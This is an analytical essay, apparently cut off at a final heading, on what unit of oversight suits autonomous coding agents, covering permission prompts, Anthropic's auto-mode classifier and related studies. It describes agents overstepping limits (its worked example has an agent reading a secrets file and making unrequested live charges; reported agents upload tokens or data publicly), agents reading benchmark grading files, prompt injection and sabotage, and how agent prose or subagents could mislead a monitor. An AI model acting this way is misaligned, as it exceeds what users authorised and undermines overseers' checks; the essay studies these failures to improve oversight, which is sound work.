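# Choosing the unit of oversight for autonomous coding agents

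## What a coding agent does and where its work can be checked

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by issuing tool calls in a loop, reading each result before it chooses the next step. A tool call is a request for one action, such as running a shell command, editing a file or fetching a web page. Because these actions affect real machines, an agent can do damage, and whoever deploys it needs a way to check its work. A reviewer could check each tool call, the code the agent hands over, or the whole job from request to result. The unit of oversight is the piece of work on which a reviewer gives one verdict. The choice of unit affects which problems the reviewer can see, how long the agent waits and how much the checking costs.

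### One task, nine tool calls

Suppose a developer at an online shop that lets friends split a bill asks an agent to fix a failing payment test. The test checks that three people's shares of a $10.00 bill add up to $10.00, and then that the shop's card payment processor accepts the charges. The shares currently add up to $9.99.

The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, sends it the request and a list of tools. The model answers with some text and usually a tool call. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how widely developers on the code-hosting site GitHub have adopted coding agents, describes what follows: the harness may ask the user for permission if the tool is a sensitive one, then it runs the tool and feeds the output back to the model. There is not much more to it than that. In the research prototype that *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026)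 presents, the program keeps a record of tools and outputs, caps the number of rounds, and stops when the model asks to finish. For the payment test, the loop might go like this:

| Call | What the agent asks for | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the payment test | Failure: the shares add up to 999 cents |
| 2 | Search for the function that splits a bill | One match, in `payments/split.py` |
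| 3 | Read that file | The function rounds every share down |
| 4 | Edit the function | File saved |
| 5 | Run the test again | The sum is right, but the test has no key for the payment company |
| 6 | Read the settings file `.env` | Several passwords and a payment key |
| 7 | Run the test with that key | Test passes |
| 8 | Save the change as a commit | Commit created |
| 9 | Propose the change for merging | Pull request created |

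The key in `.env` is the shop's live key, so call 7 sent real charges to the payment company. Nobody had asked for that.

### What evidence each unit holds

A diff is the set of lines added to and removed from the files between two versions. Here it is short:

```
 def split_payment(total_cents, people):
     share = total_cents // people
-    return [share] * people
+    shares = [share] * people
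+    shares[0] += total_cents - share * people
+    return shares
```

The fix correctly charges the odd cent to the first person. A reviewer can use the diff to check whether the arithmetic is right and whether the change suits the surrounding code. The diff doesn't show that the agent read a file of passwords, or which commands it ran. Only the fourth of the nine calls affected the diff. More generally, very different runs can end in the same patch, as Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in their paper on *TrajMark*, a method for watermarking the records that agents leave.

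A commit is a diff saved in the project's history with an author and a message. A pull request proposes merging one or more commits into the shared code, and it usually comes with a description, reviewers' comments and automatic test results. This information helps reviewers, but in our example the agent wrote both the message and the description. The message "Fixed rounding in split payments; test passes" would be true even if it left out something a reviewer needed to know.

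A reviewer who checks a single tool call sees the exact command, possibly before it runs, but learns very little about the reason for it. Call 6 is a request to read a file in the project, and call 7 is a request to run a test, which is what the developer wanted.

The trajectory is the full record of instructions, tool calls, results and, where available, the model's reasoning. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) represent it as a user request, then rounds of agent messages, tool calls and their results, then a closing message. Much of its use comes from comparing one kind of entry with another. In one of their examples, an agent extending cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects, wrote in a message that its new code would still respect conversion rules that developers had registered themselves. A reviewing agent that had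 the trajectory tested this assumption and found that the new code ignored the rules. For the payment test, the trajectory shows the agent's reading of `.env` right next to the run that used the key.

Even so, a trajectory leaves things out. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentSpy* that its smallest entry is one action. If the agent runs a script, the trajectory includes the command but not the files the script opened or the hosts it contacted. Call 7 appears as a command and the words "test passes", with no record of the connection to the payment company. Their system watches from outside the agent and records system calls (requests programs make to the operating system) and network traffic. They ran it on 77 tasks, three times each. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the tests of the final result, they found the agent doing things unrelated to the task in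 18% of cases and reading the benchmark's grading files in 7%, so a passing test is weak evidence of how the agent reached the result.

Records at that level have the opposite weakness. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), an account of how the company governs its own coding agent, observes that traditional security logs mostly record what happened, such as a process starting, a file changing or an attempted connection, but not why. To help explain why, the company also keeps the agent's own logs, which include the user's prompts, the approval decisions and the tool results.

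### Three choices in one word

A monitor is a person, program or model that judges an agent's work and can raise an alarm or stop it. Three things can vary separately: what the monitor judges, how much history it reads before judging, and when its verdict takes effect. People who talk about the "unit" of oversight tend to treat these as one thing.

A monitor that reads only call 7 finds a test run and allows it. If the monitor also reads the six earlier calls, it can notice that the key came from a file the developer never mentioned. In both cases, it judges a single tool call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a real system that uses earlier calls this way. In this mode of the company's coding agent, a model reads the user's messages and the agent's earlier calls when judging each risky call. History matters most for cumulative violations, which a monitor can recognize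 only by relating an action to earlier steps.

Checks also differ in timing. A blocking check must finish before the action takes effect, while an after-the-fact review happens later. A blocking check that stopped call 7 would have prevented the charges, whereas a review of the logs that evening could have led only to refunds and a new key. Blocking makes the agent wait for every check, though the great majority find nothing wrong. A sandbox, which limits what an agent's commands can reach, can reduce the waiting if only requests to leave it are checked. OpenAI also reviews after the fact. When security software reports that Codex did something unusual, a second AI agent examines the original request, the tool activity and the approvals, and sends its analysis to the security team.

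Where a project requires pull requests to be reviewed before merging, the review is a blocking check on the code but an after-the-fact check on the commands the agent ran along the way. By the time a colleague opens the pull request for the payment fix, the charges have gone through. Similarly, a monitor that judges a whole trajectory is too late to stop any command in it, but it can still hold up the merge.

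### Recall and false alarms

Two figures describe how well a monitor performs: recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags or blocks. Instead of recall, Anthropic reports the false-negative rate, which is 100% minus recall.

Say an agent carries out ten tasks of 100 tool calls each. Two of the tasks contain ten harmful calls apiece, so 20 calls are harmful and 980 are harmless. A monitor flags 16 of the harmful calls and 49 of the harmless ones, which gives it a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Even at these rates, 49 of its 65 alarms are false, so someone who investigates every alarm spends about three quarters of the effort on harmless calls.

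Counting the same alarms by task gives a recall of 100%, because each harmful task has at least six flagged calls. If the false alarms are spread evenly, at about five per task, all eight harmless tasks also have alarms, so the false alarm rate is 100% too. The same monitor has different figures when the unit changes, so one system's published recall for tool calls can't be compared directly with another's recall for tasks.

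The effect of history is easier to isolate, because an experimenter can keep the work under review fixed and vary only what the reviewer reads. Luo and colleagues did this with 339 implementations that coding agents had written for 113 programming tasks. A model compared each implementation with a reference solution and listed 882 problems in total. Reviewing agents then examined the same code, either with only the diff and the repository or with the trajectory as well. On average, they found 23.0% of the problems without the trajectory and 25.9% with it. The share rose in four of the six combinations of coding model and review tool and fell slightly in the other two. The gain was probably small partly because the reviewers retrieved only about a tenth of the trajectory text. When the reviewer first turned the trajectory into a list of questions, each tied to particular events, the share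 reached 30.4%. For the 51 problems that explained why an implementation had failed its task, this method raised the share found from 22.9% without the trajectory to 40.4%.

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the record of the work itself, because the reviewers with only the diff also had no task description. The trajectory includes the user's request, so some of the improvement may come just from knowing what the user wanted. In every combination, the diff-only reviewers also found problems that the others missed. These problems were defects in code, however. A diff contains no evidence of something like the reading of `.env`, so reviewing it more carefully would not help.

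### Four causes of harm

The same tool call can do harm for quite different reasons. Anthropic distinguishes four, and the payment test has room for each.

An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. For example, it lacks a key, finds one and uses it. Anthropic has recorded such cases in its internal incident log, including an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster and another that attempted changes to a production database. An honest mistake looks much the same from outside, but the agent has the facts wrong, such as mistaking the live key for a test key. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or a file, and the agent pursues the attacker's task instead of the user's. A model may also pursue a goal of its own. This includes deliberate sabotage,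 such as a fix to the rounding error that also weakens the payment code.

Anthropic blocks the action in all four cases, whatever the cause. That is reasonable for a check on single calls, but the evidence for each cause is in a different place. To recognize overeagerness, a monitor needs the user's request, because it has to compare what the user authorized with what the agent did. An honest mistake may depend on a fact that appears in neither the request nor the command, such as which account a key belongs to. Planted instructions arrive in a tool result, which a diff leaves out. Sabotage could be entirely in the diff while the trajectory looks like ordinary work, and in that case a close reading of the code may be the better check.

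The four labels are also less settled than they may appear. In its description of auto mode, Anthropic wrote that it did not see models pursuing their own goals in practice. In September 2026, OpenAI began to disclose actions by its agents that Bühler and colleagues call misaligned. In one case, an agent that already had the right data uploaded it without authorization to a public website so that its browser tool would have a link to cite. This would probably count as overeager on Anthropic's list.

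### Longer tasks

This matters more because agents also do jobs that are too long for a developer to watch from start to finish. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of task agents can handle as a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, in the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty rather than how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

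In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. That is more than three working days for a skilled person. The update also found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

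The exact number is somewhat uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's time-horizon analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR notes that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and little need to know a project's history.

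The trend probably matters more for oversight than the exact figure. A job that takes several days can involve many more commands than the nine in the payment example and produce a much larger diff. A reviewer who approves each command has to keep up with an agent that works faster than a person, while one who waits for the pull request may not learn of early problems until days later.

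## Permission prompts: a person approves each command

A permission prompt pauses a coding agent before a single tool call until a person approves or rejects it. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows a prompt before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Manual mode was the default until August 2026. Anthropic has since made an automated check the default for interactive sessions on every plan, though users can switch back.

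Prompts made sense as a default because they need no setup. In March 2026 Anthropic placed them midway between sandboxing the agent and switching off all checks. A sandbox is safe, but someone has to configure it for each new capability, and it stops isolating the agent once a task needs the network. Switching off all checks takes no maintenance but leaves the user unprotected. A prompt also involves a person, who may know something that isn't recorded anywhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes major platforms converging on agents that pause before consequential actions and resume only after an explicit decision, but it warns that approving every action is already showing strain.

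### What the person sees

The example prompt in Anthropic's documentation has the title "Bash command", a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test` and a question about whether to proceed. The user can say yes, say no, switch to the automated check, or say yes and turn off future prompts for that kind of command. For a shell command, this last option saves a rule for all later sessions in the same repository. Read-only commands, such as `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, normally run without a prompt.

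In the payment test, the developer got no prompt for call 6 if the agent used `cat` to read the passwords in `.env`. The first prompt was for call 1, an ordinary test run, and the developer could reasonably have answered "don't ask again". Depending on how the agent wrote the command, that answer might also have covered call 7, and the live charges would then have gone out without a prompt.

Even when a prompt appears, it may not help much. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in commercial products show only a raw one-line command, which tells the user less than a plan or a diff preview would. Even a command that looks routine, such as `python3 setup.py`, can run a long program, and approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzed 290 reports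 of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a command that is acceptable on its own can be the last step in a forbidden series of actions, so some researchers want approval screens to show earlier steps.

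### How people answer

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had reported 93% in March. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people read the prompts, because if only one in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but suspects that many users click through by reflex.

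Its data on settings supports that suspicion better than the approval rate does. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules cover a whole interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. Users have stopped reviewing the commands that run without a prompt, and the 97% doesn't include them.

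Users describe themselves as somewhat more careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that, of 16 users, only three read prompts carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

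### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation of coding work, but not which behavior the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's response. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

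The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also tested auto mode, its automated check, on the same commands, and it blocked 937, or 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

So adding these testers to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands, and 110 would have passed both.

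The testers also got worse over a session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic treats this as evidence of fatigue, which is probably right, but it doesn't report whether the vendor randomized the dangerous command's position. If the position wasn't random, some of the drop could come from differences between people, since someone who approves everything quickly would reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. The early figure seems more important to me than the decline, because testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even before they had much chance to tire. Fewer prompts might bring the later catch rate closer to 17%, which is still poor.

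The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to developers in general. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result while announcing that the product would become the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no project of their own to lose. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, so the testers may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic reports no false alarm rate for the testers, and each of them saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether some individuals are reliably good at spotting dangerous commands.

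In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that constant confirmation prompts don't produce safe behavior. He also pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the commands, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

An independent experiment from the same month produced a far higher figure in a different setting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave people from outside the software industry a simulated day of 18 actions by a personal assistant, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. Unlike in an ordinary coding session, they saw few prompts, each prompt was in plain language, and more than a third of the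 actions were ones they ought to refuse. The rate varied a lot by action. Of the 34 people, 27 refused to let the assistant post publicly that the user was traveling, but only four refused an unrequested call to the airport.

Yan's results also count against the idea that people will read carefully if the system asks less often. A second group saw prompts for only ten of the actions, including all seven bad ones, and blocked 53.9%. But a drop from 18 prompts to ten is small compared with a drop from hundreds to a handful, so this result isn't conclusive.

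### Are people better at judging plans?

Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent explores the project and proposes a set of changes before it edits anything. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, and says that they scrutinize plans more often. I think the figures show that people engage with plans, but not that a plan is the better unit for a human reviewer.

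One problem is that users can reject a plan for reasons other than safety. When a plan is ready, the user can approve it or choose "No, keep planning", which Anthropic's documentation describes as the way to tell the agent what to change. A developer who wants a different library or a shorter function name adds to the 39% just as much as one who has spotted a step that would delete a database. A request to run a test leaves little room for such preferences. Plans are also much rarer than commands and contain an explanation, so people have more time to review each one and more to object to.

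Rejection rates also differ between tools. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a deployment of another planning tool, HULA, in which engineers approved 82% of the plans it generated. The difference in rejection rates does not show that HULA's users were worse at spotting harm.

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review plans. Six skimmed the plans, limited their time on them or moved on without reviewing them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result. One participant spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line, which makes sense only if the risk lies in the code.

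*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the question more directly with 248 people and an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making credit card payments. Involving people in planning and execution could repair flawed plans and improve results. But it didn't make people better at judging when to trust the agent, perhaps because plausible plans misled them. The agent used an older model and the tasks weren't programming, but plausible plans are no less common now.

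Plans also leave things out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of one command. For the payment test, a good plan would have been to find the rounding error, correct it, run the test and open a pull request, and a careful developer would have approved it. The agent looked for a key only because the second test run failed, and the plan couldn't have included a problem that nobody knew about yet.

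A fairer comparison would plant a harmful step in a plan and count how many people object to it, as Anthropic did with commands. Until someone does that, the gap between 39% and 3% is a reason to ask people about plans when their preferences matter, but it doesn't show how reliably they catch harmful steps.

### Serious harm in real sessions

The tester study measured what people approve, but not how often real work goes wrong. To study harm in real work, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity grade of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained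 harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not the risk of using each mode. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 100 of which end in serious harm, and the safety systems flag all the harmful ones. If false alarms bring the flagged totals to 1,587 for manual approval and 4,167 for auto mode, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%. The risk would be identical, and auto mode would look better only because it had more false alarms. With different flagging rates, the true gap could also be larger than the published one. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions or the share flagged in each mode, so readers can't convert the percentages into risks. Both figures also leave out any harm that the safety systems missed.

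Another difficulty is that auto mode was still optional in May and June, so the people who turned it on may have had different habits and projects. They may also have given the agent longer tasks, which would leave more opportunities for harm in each session and make auto mode look worse than it is. The comparison is still a useful check on the experiment because it comes from real work and shows a difference in the same direction. I wouldn't put much weight on the size of the gap.

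### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers who review code carefully may not take more care over permission prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other respondents, 67% did so, and the difference was not statistically significant.

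The measure is broad. The survey listed seven types of action, and a developer who reviews six of them closely but not the seventh still counts. For individual types, the share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. The answers are also self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out duplicates, rushed answers and similar problems. The survey does show fairly well that developers who review one unit carefully don't necessarily take the same care with another. A developer who would have noticed a mistake in the payment function might still have approved call 7 without much thought.

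People who inspected diffs were an encouraging exception. They were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. But 70% of developers who were aware of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, to account for the possibility that heavier users hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more without close review, so prompts may get the least attention where agents have the most freedom. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited agent actions, so most had no later review that could catch mistaken approvals.

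### How often should an agent ask?

If asking about every command wears people out and asking only at the end lets mistakes spread, the best frequency should be somewhere in between. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out where in *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. They first watched eight people supervise agents. The participants commonly checked whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they went back through the steps to find the first error, explained the correction and waited for the agent to redo the work from there.

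The model represents each part of this pattern by the time it takes. These times can differ from step to step, but the formula is easier to read if they are constant. The numbers below are the ones Zhou and colleagues used for image editing, one of their test tasks.

| Symbol | Meaning | Image editing |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the agent gets a step right | 91% |
| *c* | Time to confirm the result at a checkpoint | 10 seconds |
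| *d* | Time to inspect one step when looking for an error | 3 seconds |
| *f* | Time to explain the correction | Left out, as it doesn't affect the best schedule |
| *r* | Time for the agent to redo one step | 10 seconds |

Say the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next checkpoint comes after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the task is:

```
T(i, j) = c
        + P(steps i+1 to j are all right) × V(j)
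        + the sum, for each m from i+1 to j, of
          P(first error is at step m)
          × [ (m − i)·d + f + (j − m + 1)·r + V(m − 1) ]
```

*V*(*j*) is the expected time remaining after step *j* if the system chooses all later checkpoints optimally. It is zero once the user has confirmed the final step. The first line is the time the check itself takes. The second covers the case where nothing has gone wrong, and the rest adds up the possible errors, each weighted by its probability. The system works backwards from the end of the task and picks the *j* that minimizes *T*.

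In a 12-step task with the first checkpoint after step 4, the chance that the first four steps are all right is 0.91⁴, or about 69%. The chance that step 2 is the first wrong one is 0.91 × 0.09, or about 8%. In that case the user inspects two steps, which takes 6 seconds, and the agent redoes steps 2, 3 and 4, which takes 30. Over the whole task, checking after every step adds about 147 seconds on average, and checking only at the end adds about 116. Checking after steps 4, 8 and 12 is the best schedule and adds about 78.

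To test the idea, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checkpoints and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, a saving of 13.5%. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the intermediate checks. Almost all of the benefit came when errors occurred early in the task, where the checkpoints saved about 29% of the time. When errors occurred late, the extra checks took slightly more time than they saved. The study didn't include a group that approved every step, so it doesn't directly test how the model's schedule compares with the prompts in a coding agent.

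The larger problem for oversight is that the model optimizes only for time. As the agent becomes more reliable, the best schedule has fewer checks, and in a simulated task of 16 steps with 99% reliability, only the final check remains. That is efficient if the agent can redo a bad step, but not if the step can't be redone, such as a charge to someone's card. Zhou and colleagues recognize this and suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

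The model also assumes that a person who checks a wrong result will recognize it, but Anthropic's testers missed more than 86% of the dangerous commands, and they did worse the more prompts they had seen. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) includes this kind of fatigue in its own model. In that model, safety is highest when the system sends only some of the risky actions to a person, because each extra request makes the reviewer more likely to approve the next one without reading it.

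## Claude Code auto mode: a model checks each risky tool call

In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, answers the permission prompts that Claude Code would otherwise show to a person. The unit of oversight is still one tool call, and the call still waits for the check. In March 2026 Anthropic recommended auto mode to people who had switched off all checks, but conceded that anyone who carefully reviewed every action might be worse off with it. The study of 1,053 testers later suggested that few people review that carefully.

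### Which calls reach the classifier

Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order, and most actions get approval before they reach the classifier. It first applies the user's or their organization's rules for allowing, denying or asking about particular actions. It then approves read-only actions, such as opening a file or searching the code, because they change nothing. It also approves edits to files inside the project, since developers need these constantly and can review them later in version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

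Auto mode suspends the broad rules that many users had written, such as those that cover every Python command. Narrow rules stay in force, but Anthropic's configuration guide warns that even these can let through a destructive argument that their author didn't foresee. Cautious users can choose a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, though they will wait longer.

Auto mode also checks some edits inside the project. Git's internal folder, shell startup files and Claude Code's own settings can affect what runs later or what the agent may do. In its documentation, Anthropic calls these protected paths, and in auto mode edits to them normally go to the classifier even when a rule allows them.

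The classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and is now Claude Sonnet 5 by default. It works in up to two stages. In the first, its instructions are to err on the side of blocking and to answer only yes or no, without reasoning. If it doesn't block the action, the action runs. If it does, the model gets the same input with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding, and its second answer is final. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the slower reasoning. The second stage can also reuse most of the computation from the first.

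### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions to the agent and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own prose and the results of its tool calls from the classifier's input.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. For example, the agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier, and the classifier might accept that claim. Anthropic removes tool results because they can contain an attacker's text. Suppose a file tells the agent to post the contents of `.env` to a web address, and the agent obeys. The classifier can block the command without reading the file, because the user's request gives no reason to send passwords to an outside address. A separate program scans tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads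 them and adds a warning if it finds any. An attack therefore has to get past the scan, mislead the agent and produce a command that looks harmless to a classifier that hasn't read the attacker's text.

Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse on a set of overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. The classifier missed the fewest harmful actions when it was given only the tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

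Without tool results, the classifier's input often doesn't show where a detail came from. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the input doesn't show whether the agent got that ID from a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

The classifier is supposed to judge a command by its real effect and not just its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier looks back at the call that wrote the script. It treats commands joined together as one action. Its default rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code without good reason, and skipping review or interfering with other people's work. For most of these, the user can clear a block by asking for the exact action. For example, a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, needs a request like "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the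 repo."

Under these rules, auto mode would probably have let the payment test run with the live key. The search, the two file reads and the edit would have skipped the classifier. It would have checked call 7, the test run itself, unless a narrow rule already covered the command. But the defaults permit an agent to read `.env` and send a credential to the service it belongs to, and this key belongs to the payment company. The classifier might not have had a record of call 6 either, since the current version also leaves read-only lookups out of its input. It would have been more likely to block the test if the developer had written "don't make real charges", because it treats stated limits as reasons to block. Even then, the command might not have shown that the key was live.

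The classifier looks for stated limits in the conversation at every check, so it can also miss a limit if Claude Code drops the message that contained it while shortening a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

### Work handed to other agents

A coding agent can give part of its job to another agent, called a subagent. This causes a problem for a check that relies on the user's messages, because the subagent receives the main agent's instructions instead of the user's. Suppose the developer asked only for a fix to the payment test, but the main agent told a subagent to delete old payment records. A classifier that watched only the subagent would find a clear request for the deletion.

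The classifier therefore checks the task description before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with what the developer asked for. It then checks the subagent's actions one at a time under the usual rules. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews the subagent's work and report, because something the subagent read might have hijacked it. If the review flags a problem, the main agent still receives the report, with a security warning at the top. By then the subagent's actions have taken effect, so the warning can influence only what the main agent does next.

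### Error rates by stage

Anthropic published error rates for each stage in March 2026. It measured false alarms on real tool calls by its employees and misses on two sets of harmful actions.

| | Harmless real calls blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cases in the set** | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| **Fast filter alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
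| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can overturn a block but can't add one, so it can reduce false blocks but may also add misses. Out of 10,000 harmless calls, it cut false blocks from about 850 to about 40. It also made the classifier miss about five more of the 52 overeager actions and 39 more of the 1,000 leaks. It is easy to see why Anthropic accepted the extra misses, since an agent falsely blocked on about one in twelve harmless calls would be close to useless.

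The 17% miss rate is the more realistic of the two because it comes from actions in real sessions, but it is also less certain. It represents about nine misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. It leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to catch.

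In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the force-push, deletion or infrastructure change as dangerous but was wrong about what the user had consented to. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new action. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

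Under the current documentation, consent counts only if the user names both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch. An approval normally covers a single action. It is unclear how much these rules have reduced the 17% figure.

### From one call to a whole session

A false alarm rate of 0.4% looks negligible, but a long session gives it many chances. Suppose the classifier checks 200 harmless calls in a session, and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a false block:

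```
P(at least one false block) = 1 − (1 − 0.004)^200 ≈ 0.55
```

So about 55% of such sessions would contain at least one false block, and the average would be 0.8 per session. With the fast filter alone, the average would be 17.

If every block ended the session, false blocks would make more than half of these long jobs fail. Instead, the agent receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After most false blocks, the agent needs one retry. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If nobody is there to answer, the agent now keeps working without the blocked action, whereas Claude Code originally ended the run.

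Letting the agent continue also gives it more chances to do something harmful. Suppose an overeager agent tries three versions of an action the user wouldn't want, and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each one. It would block all three only 57% of the time.

Both calculations assume that the classifier's errors are independent, which is doubtful because their causes persist. If the classifier hasn't been told that a storage service belongs to the user's company, it will tend to block every upload there. Anthropic's documentation says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure. If all false blocks came in consecutive runs of three, an average of 0.8 per session would mean that only about 23% of sessions had any, but each of those would reach the limit of three in a row. Misses probably cluster too, because a classifier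 that has wrongly concluded that the user consented to one action may well make the same mistake when the agent tries something similar.

Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, that roughly 10% of session transcripts at Gusto, a small-business software company, have included a denial since mid-May 2026. This is far below 55%, but the two figures are compatible because, at 0.4% per call, a session with only about 26 checked calls has a 10% chance of a false block, and one Gusto engineer describes working in twenty-minute bursts. Gusto's figure also includes correct blocks. Anthropic treats the 10% as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing people down, but that depends on how many of the denials were correct, which the figure doesn't show.

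Each check also makes the agent wait for another model call, and on some business accounts the tokens it uses count toward the bill. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) presents a different model-based approver, which took a median of 3.3 seconds when it had no extra evidence to examine. Two hundred waits of that length would add 11 minutes to a session. Auto mode probably adds less, since most of its checks end after a one-word answer. But Anthropic says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

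### An independent test with ambiguous requests

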